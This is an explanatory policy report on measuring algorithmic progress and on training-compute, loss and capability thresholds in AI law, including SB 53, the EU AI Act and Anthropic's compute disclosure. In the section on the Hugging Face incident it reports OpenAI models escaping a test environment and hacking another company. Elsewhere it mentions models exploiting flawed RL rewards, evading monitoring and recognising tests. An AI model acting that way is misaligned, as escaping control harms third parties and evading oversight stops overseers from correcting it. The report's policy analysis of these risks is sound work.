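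Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% describes how much worse off the company would be if it had stayed with LSTMs. It doesn't predict what would happen if the company's compute stopped growing, because its lead over the LSTM would then stop growing too. Training runs kept growing throughout the period that the 2024 estimate covers, so a formula in which methods improve only with time will count some of the effect of scale as the effect of new inventions. Forethought made a rough correction using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute, but would have doubled about every 13 months if every run had been held at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of the improvement at that fixed scale came from the Transformer.

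If Gundlach's team are right, most of the 22,000-fold gain came from two discoveries that became more valuable as developers spent more, rather than from a steady stream of discoveries that a small laboratory could use. Limits on compute would then have held back much of the gain as well.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Because the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 operations, the 2023 figure requires extending the LSTM curve by about five powers of ten. The points lie close to the fitted lines, but a small error in slope makes a large difference over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed. The total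 then ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of their paper put the total at 6,930.

The Transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the gain at both ends of that range. The evidence is therefore stronger for the conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes dominated than for any particular estimate of the total gain.

The comparison could still be wrong if the LSTMs were poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, and Gundlach's team accept that more careful tuning might improve the LSTM's curve. There is some precedent in machine translation, where Chen and colleagues matched the Transformer's performance by adding newer training techniques to a recurrent network. On the other hand, the models in these experiments processed only 128 tokens at a time. Transformers probably have a larger advantage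 on longer passages, so the experiments may understate their lead.

The study also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or any methods introduced after 2023. Developers have clearly kept improving their methods. Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its 2026 models with no more than 10^26 operations is evidence of this, but it doesn't show whether the newer gains depend on scale.

### The dispute over mixture of experts

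The assumed factor of 2 for mixture of experts may be too low. Gundlach's team took it from earlier comparisons, several of which found that an ordinary model needed up to about twice the compute to do equally well. Forethought cites two papers with much higher estimates. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a factor of 20 at 10^20. In both papers the gain increases with compute.

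These two results are hard to reconcile, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale. Both show the gain growing with scale, but neither establishes how fast. If we replace the factor of 2 with 7, and assume that the gains multiply, the total at the 2023 level rises from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and the scale-dependent share goes from 88% to about 97%. In the example of the company that invents nothing, the models would then seem to improve every year even against an ordinary Transformer, because they were getting bigger.

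Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but left them out because they fall outside the period studied. For models trained today, the evidence against a constant factor of 2 seems fairly strong.

### How much of the progress is better data

This evidence reveals little about data, which may matter more than architecture. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from choosing and making better training text. His best example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, although the two openly available models have nearly the same architecture. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers gave it large amounts of specially made mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge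 compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam since birth. To test his idea, he suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the gains from newer training data with those from newer model recipes. Patel and Han chose one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The earliest collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the latest searched far more of the web and trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and collections with up to 10^19 operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newer data gave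 a gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes gave 3.7.

As in Gundlach's experiments, the gains did not multiply. Over the six years, the newest data alone gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newest recipe alone gave 3.7-fold. Multiplying these would give 44-fold, but the two together gave only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. This is the lowest yearly rate in any of these studies. Patel and Han say it may be too low, because some improvements in model design probably help only in larger models or with longer texts, and because they did not test better tokenisers or synthetic data.

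They also doubt that the advantage of data over design would hold for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a great deal. A large model can absorb nearly everything, and strict filtering may leave it with too little text, which fits the finding that filtering can do harm at high compute. Many improvements in model design were valuable because they stopped large training runs from failing. Comparisons between small models don't measure that benefit, because small models all train without trouble.

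Gundlach's team allowed a factor of at most 3 for better data, a quarter of what Patel and Han found. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group measured. Gundlach's experiments measured loss on one fixed collection of web text, and training a model on mathematics problems doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting web pages. One of Gundlach's coauthors wrote in a LessWrong comment on *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that their results concern loss and do not show that data explains the progress that other improvements leave unexplained. The two studies are compatible, since architecture may explain most of the fall in loss over the decade and data most of the recent rise in benchmark scores.

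Whether the gains from data depend on scale matters for regulation. If they don't, small developers can easily share in them by using public text collections. In Patel and Han's experiments, a developer with only 10^19 operations got most of its improvement from data that anyone can download. But most of the collections they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selection can improve data only up to a limit.

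Researchers know least about reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models' gains on some mathematics and science benchmarks were equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. The Epoch AI writer's best guess is that all training methods together, including reinforcement learning, improve tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to be scale-dependent, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can learn from rewards, and small models rarely succeed at hard tasks. Several researchers have found that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Epoch AI points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves,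 as scale-dependent improvements would. But Forethought knows of no study that calculates the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning at each level of compute, as Gundlach's team did for pre-training.

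## Training-compute thresholds in law

As of December 2026, training-compute thresholds are in force in the European Union, California and South Korea. New York's takes effect in January 2027.

### What the thresholds trigger

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
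| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish transparency reports and report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further criteria | Assess and reduce risks over the system's life, and monitor incidents | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

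Under the European law, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the compute threshold, but it may contest the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. Training compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so a developer that has a stronger model write its training text must count the compute used to generate that text.

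California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer, and one with annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and tell the state about safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state their risk assessments.

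No Californian official can extend the law to models below its compute threshold. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They excluded foundation models below that threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's proposed power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

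New York and Illinois have followed California with laws that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has not replaced the federal threshold that President Trump revoked.

### The argument for a compute threshold

The case for these laws has four premises:

1. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
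2. More capable models can do more harm.
3. A developer knows how much compute a model will use before its training ends.
4. Few developers use enough compute to cross the line.

If all four hold, a government can identify early which models are most likely to be dangerous, without burdening most of the industry.

Heim and Koessler defend a more modest version, in which compute serves as a first filter. They argue that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer tests, and that the results of those tests, rather than the number of operations alone, should decide which precautions the developer has to take.

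A compute threshold used as a first filter can include harmless models, whose developers then run some unnecessary tests, but it should rarely miss dangerous ones, because nobody has to test a model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore requires nearly all dangerous models to be above the threshold, and is weakened little if many safe models are there too. Compute can meet this requirement without being a good measure of risk. Better training methods make the requirement harder to meet, because they move capable models below the threshold.

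The European law is fairly close to what Heim and Koessler describe, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can also cover models below the threshold. Under SB 53, the threshold alone determines whether a model is covered, so a dangerous model below it remains exempt until the legislature amends the law.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that compute is even a good filter. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so any threshold a government sets will soon capture the wrong models. Several of her examples are small models that outperform larger, older ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) did better on standard benchmarks than Falcon 180B (2023). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token, training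 Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations and training Falcon took about 4 × 10^24, over five times as many.

Hooker adds that developers can make a finished model more capable with hardly any more training compute, by giving it tools or more time to compute an answer. She also objects that nobody had published evidence that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. She proposes a threshold that changes with the models being released, combined with an index of several risk measures. Heim and Koessler also want compute used alongside other evidence. They disagree with her mainly about whether compute is reliable enough to use for choosing which models to examine.

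Hooker's comparison of Llama and Falcon uses models from different years, so it shows that the link between compute and capability shifts over time, which Heim and Koessler accept. It would be a stronger objection to their position if developers with much less compute regularly matched the leaders' models from the same year, because the filter would then miss dangerous models from the day it took effect.

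Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk. A weather model can be the best in the world without being dangerous, while a small model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen. The revoked American order therefore set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. Risk also depends on a model's safeguards and on how many people can use it. These are reasons to have more than one threshold, or to test the models that exceed one. They don't by themselves make compute useless as a guide to risk from general-purpose models, because those models' ability to help with hacking or biology has tended to rise along with their other abilities.

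### How a fixed line erodes

Suppose that a capability needs C₀ operations today and that better methods divide the requirement by g every year. After t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

and the requirement falls tenfold in ln(10)/ln(g) years. The table starts from a capability that needs 10^26 operations today and uses four rates of progress from the range that researchers have estimated. The costs assume the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used.

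| Yearly progress | Operations needed after two years | Rental cost | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | $8 million | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2 million | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | $270,000 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | $20,000 | 7 months |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer in 2028 could train the equivalent of a model now at California's threshold with compute just above the European threshold. If they become six times as efficient each year, the compute needed would be well below both thresholds. At the highest rate of progress, a private individual could afford to train such a model, and it is hard to see how any threshold on training compute could work.

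The highest rates, 16-fold and 60-fold, come from Scher's study of catching up, so they apply to developers reproducing an existing capability. The lower rates are a better guide for a capability that no model yet has.

All four rows also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If gains grow with compute, each successive invention of the same kind cuts the requirement by a smaller factor. With the growing gain from the earlier example, (C/10^18)^(1/4), the first invention cuts a requirement of 10^26 operations to 10^24, a factor of 100. The second saves a factor of 32, and the third a factor of 13. Since the evidence suggests that several of the largest past gains grew with compute, the lower rows of the table probably understate the compute that small developers would need, unless those developers can distil larger models.

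A better method lets developers with less compute reach a given level of performance, which makes it cheaper to match an existing model. Researchers call this the access effect. The method also has a performance effect, which is that developers with a fixed amount of compute can reach a higher level. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls sixfold each year, a company that keeps every run just under 10^26 operations could in two years build a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations with today's methods. The threshold could therefore fail to cover a large company's new models even if the company never reduced its compute.

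### More models above the line

Growing budgets have the opposite effect. If training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, a developer that now uses 6 × 10^24 operations will reach 10^26 in two years. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models this growth would push over fixed thresholds, by extrapolating total training compute and how developers had divided it among models of different sizes. It projects, with 90% confidence, 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. In the forecast, the number of new models above each threshold also rises every year.

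This growth weakens the premise that compute thresholds cover few developers, at least for the European threshold. Regulators who expected to examine a handful of models might have to examine dozens a year, many of them unremarkable by then. SB 53 is less affected because its more demanding duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, however many models exceed its compute threshold.

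The two trends do not cancel out, because they affect different developers. As some developers spend more each year, more new models cross a fixed threshold, and it can become too low to pick out the few leading ones. Better methods let other developers reproduce an old capability on a small budget, so the same threshold can also become too high to catch a cheap copy of the model that worried legislators when they chose the number.

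The forecast also depends on knowing how much compute developers use, which most of the leading companies keep secret. Kumar and Manning had to work partly from outside estimates, and such estimates turned out to be too high for one of the largest developers.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan stated on Anthropic's behalf that most of its 2026 Claude models took no more than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of capability, and backslashN quotes him as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less". Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high and that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

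The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people had expected, and that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone may miss some highly capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects that progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow, as AI takes over more of the work of improving algorithms. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of individual training runs.

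McCandlish also said that Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. He thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, although he can't see competitors' figures.

The disclosure is a more serious test of the filter than Hooker's examples because it concerns leading models from the current year. Under SB 53, a leading model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a "frontier model". Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained one model above the threshold. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, so the company could lawfully release a model below the threshold without a report.

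That is awkward because the law's main purpose is to produce information. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, by having companies disclose how they manage risks and letting public bodies check their claims. If the most capable models are often below the threshold, the evidence will be missing where it would be most useful. One of the legislature's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. But the models in Anthropic's disclosure come from one of the largest companies, and some of them were at the frontier.

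It is less clear how much this weakens the link between compute and capability. If every leading developer uses less compute than outsiders assumed, the ranking of models by compute could still resemble their ranking by capability, and the threshold would just be too high. If Anthropic instead gets much more from each operation than its rivals do, as McCandlish believes, a lower threshold would help. But models trained with equal compute would still differ considerably in capability, so no single threshold would cleanly separate the capable ones. Other companies would have to publish comparable figures before anyone could tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

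The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. In reply to backslashN, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Claude Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. He supposes that the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26, and guesses that methods introduced in 2026 reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three. A developer using those methods would then still need about 10^26 operations to match it. If he is right, training a model as capable as early Fable 5 now takes roughly the amount of compute set by California's threshold, and another small improvement in methods would bring it below the threshold.

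Nesov's own estimates show how uncertain an outsider's count can be. He had guessed that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations at 8-bit precision, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips' worth of compute. After the disclosure he thought 25,000 might be closer. Counting is difficult partly because the amount of work in an "operation" varies with precision. Chips usually do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and by Nesov's figures Nvidia's Rubin chips do it 4.4 times as fast. SB 53 counts both kinds of operation equally, so two developers could run the same chips for the same time and end up on different sides of the threshold because one used lower precision.

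The premise that compute is known early holds for developers but not necessarily for regulators. Anthropic could calculate the compute for its own models in advance, and the law relies on developers to do so. But a regulator who had used public estimates to choose which Claude models to ask about would have started with the wrong list. Heim and Koessler suggest that cloud providers confirm the totals, which would help as long as the law requires someone to report them.

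### The Hugging Face incident

According to IT之家, McCandlish gave the example of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. He said that relying on the threshold of 10^26 operations alone had left the incident outside regulation.

OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI afterwards asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack happened in July 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

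*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident did not meet the "reporting threshold" in that law, SB 53. The phrase could refer to the compute used to train the models or to the seriousness of the incident. McCandlish blames the compute threshold. If he is right, a model that SB 53 doesn't count as a frontier model was capable enough to break into another company's systems, and a first filter is supposed to catch models that dangerous.

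SB 53's definition of an incident could also have been an obstacle. A developer that loses control of a frontier model must report it only if this causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* gives the law's definition of catastrophic harm as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or property damage above $1 billion. A break-in at a software company might well meet none of these conditions, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it even with a threshold of 10^25 operations.

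Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho's readers that choosing it over his stricter bill, SB 1047, had been a mistake. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety testing and the ability to shut a model down. But until 2027 it would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or to versions that a developer had fine-tuned from them at considerable expense. If compute was the reason SB 53 didn't apply, SB 1047 probably wouldn't have covered the same models either.

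### Lower the line, index it, or add other tests

The simplest response is Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. This would match California's threshold to Europe's, and the California Department of Technology must consider international thresholds when it recommends changes. The law would cover more models, since roughly twice as many exceed 10^25 as exceed 10^26 in Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028. But if the revenue test stays, the heaviest duties would still fall on a small number of wealthy companies, which can afford to test models that turn out to be harmless. That extra testing seems acceptable for a first filter.

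A single reduction would not help for long, though. A tenfold cut makes up for about two years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, or 15 months at sixfold. Legislation takes up much of that time. A California bill ordinarily takes effect in the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. By then, at sixfold progress, a capability that needed 10^26 operations in December 2026 would need only about 1.4 × 10^25, barely above the new threshold.

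A government could instead lower the threshold on a schedule that matches the rate at which methods improve, so that it stays at a constant level of capability. But estimates of that rate vary too much for a reliable formula. Suppose officials start at 10^26 operations and lower the threshold sixfold a year. After two years it would be 2.8 × 10^24. If the true rate had been threefold, the threshold would be four times lower than necessary, and some developers would run extra tests. If it had been 16-fold, the threshold would be seven times too high and would miss models it was meant to cover. In just under four years the threshold would reach 10^23, the level that the European Commission's guidelines use as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It would then no longer separate the most capable models from other general-purpose ones.

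Kumar and Manning examined a different way to index the threshold, which ties it to the largest training run so far. If the law covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a steady workload for a regulator. Such a threshold rises as the largest developers use more compute. Suppose the largest run today used 3 × 10^26 operations, which sets the threshold at 3 × 10^25. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold would reach 4.8 × 10^26 in two years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, a developer could by then match today's largest model with about 8 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold.

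The better choice of threshold depends on which risk a government wants to address. A new capability will probably appear first at a developer with both good methods and a great deal of compute, and a threshold tied to the largest training run would usually cover that developer. Reproducing a known capability takes less compute every year, so any threshold low enough to cover all later copies would soon apply to a huge number of harmless models. Governments have to rely on other measures against copies, such as protecting existing models from theft or strengthening the systems an attacker would target.

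The European Union can revise its threshold more easily than California can. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, and lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, which it must do every year. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, four weeks after Anthropic published its figures.

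The evidence best supports keeping compute as one filter among several. The European law already does this on paper, but the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold only if it learns that the model exists and what it can do. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed one gap by including models that a developer had distilled from a larger covered model at a cost of more than $5 million. Other proposals would make some duties independent of compute. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing both during training and before release. These recommendations are not law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*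 (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

Compute will probably keep some role in California's revised definitions because of the criteria SB 53 sets for revising them. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold based on the planned number of operations does well on the first two criteria, while a capability test does badly on the first because it requires a trained model. Compute has been harder to verify than its supporters hoped, since outsiders learned the approximate scale of Anthropic's 2026 models only when the company chose to publish it.

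## Limits based on loss, capability or the developer

A compute threshold becomes less strict whenever methods improve, because developers can do more with the same number of operations. Governments could instead base limits on the results of training, measured by a model's loss or its test scores. Or they could regulate every company above a certain size, whatever models it builds.

### Why a loss limit keeps up with better methods

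On a chart of loss against compute, a compute cap is a vertical line and a loss limit is a horizontal one. When a better method shifts the scaling curve, a developer under a compute cap can train a model with a lower loss, while a developer under a loss limit has to stop after using less compute.

The curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the modern Transformer gives a loss of 4.16 at 10^17 operations. Suppose a new method lowers the coefficient a by 10%. Under a cap of 10^17 operations, a developer could then train a model with a loss of 3.94. If the rule instead barred losses below 4.16, the developer could only match the old result, using about 3.2 × 10^16 operations, a third of the compute. That rule would also apply to a small developer who reaches 4.16 with little compute.

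*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, who prefers loss to compute alone for this reason. Speaking personally, the employee said that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits of this kind in his November 22, 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He thinks new and surprising abilities appear mainly as that prediction improves, whether people or AI systems do the research.

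He also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses are far lower than losses on web text because code is more predictable. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to choosing among 2.1.

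Pachocki wants developers to promise not to go beyond "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define "well enough" by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), quotes his forecast that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

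There may be little time to agree on a limit based on loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months at the recent rate, compared with nearly three years at the earlier one.

A shared limit also requires companies to measure loss the same way. Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If one company's system splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and another's into 1,250, two models that predict the passage equally well will have losses of, say, 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make its models look closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number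 of characters would solve this problem. Choosing the text is harder, because each company now tests its models on its own private code. Only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty of comparing companies, along with three other problems that Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Loss does not show developers which dangers to test for, and it does not measure progress after pre-training. Nobody knows its lowest possible value either, so nobody can say how much improvement is still possible below a given limit.

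### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but he objected to basing a limit on loss.

His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared the losses that OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. oaoage gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

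| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's history suggests that this gap can be very large. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years earlier. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could still have built most of its reasoning models, but not its 2026 models, whose losses are much lower.

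Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress could continue under a limit on loss. He measured the loss of the pretrained models behind 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a linear formula to predict a model's capability score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models overall.

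If the same holds for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly to them, especially because companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever it doesn't cover. Still, halving the speed would be a substantial effect, larger than Kaplan's examples might suggest.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can game the measure. Under a limit, companies would want bad scores, and it is easier to make a model look worse than to make it better. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his argument that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss rises while the model stays as useful as before. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice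 that trick, but would find it harder to object to a company that trained on less text resembling the test set, since companies have many legitimate reasons to change their training data.

The last objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. If the reward scoring has flaws, the model can learn to exploit them. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also points out that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

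How much this matters depends on how far companies could replace pre-training with reinforcement learning, and nobody has measured that under an actual limit. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as they can, so a limit might redirect less effort than Kaplan expects. His objections are also strongest against a limit based on loss alone, whereas Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues take a similar view of a simple agreement not to train any model with a lower loss for at least a few months, which they judged good but weaker than other ways to slow development.

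### Capability tests and combined indices

Besides loss, Kaplan wants companies to track the overall capability of finished models, the models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A test of the finished model reflects every improvement in method, whether from pre-training, better data, distillation or reinforcement learning, so a capability limit still works when the scaling curve shifts.

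No single benchmark works for long, because models soon get nearly every question right. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, as the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. In its standard form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Statisticians estimate all these numbers together from a table of results that can have gaps, so a new model can get a score on the same scale without being tested on the old, easy benchmarks.

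This makes an index a better legal trigger than any one benchmark, but its scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the frontier's usual rate of 16.6 points a year, that interval spans about five months of progress. If a law set its limit at 155, officials could not be sure whether Gemini 3 Pro was above it.

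An overall score can also hide a dangerous speciality, since a model might be average at most tasks but unusually good at designing pathogens. Most of the long-running benchmarks cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may have been slower on tasks that are harder to check. Governments would therefore need separate tests for particular dangers and would use the index as a general guide.

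Timing is a more basic weakness, because a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. Developers can get earlier results by testing unfinished models. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months if that came sooner. Developers can also try to forecast the results. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict benchmark scores, some directly from compute or release date and others through an intermediate measure of general ability. But a forecast based on past compute goes wrong when a new method changes the relationship between compute and capability, which is when regulators most need the warning.

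Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about that model's release, argues that outside testers with limited access may miss a dangerous ability that users later find with more time and better techniques. The post contrasts this limited access with the access given by Google DeepMind, which let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. A developer that wants to stay below a limit has little reason to help testers find more abilities. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

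Even testers with good access may be unable to show the public their evidence. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so a regulator could learn the result, but outsiders could not check the reasoning.

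### Rules triggered by the developer

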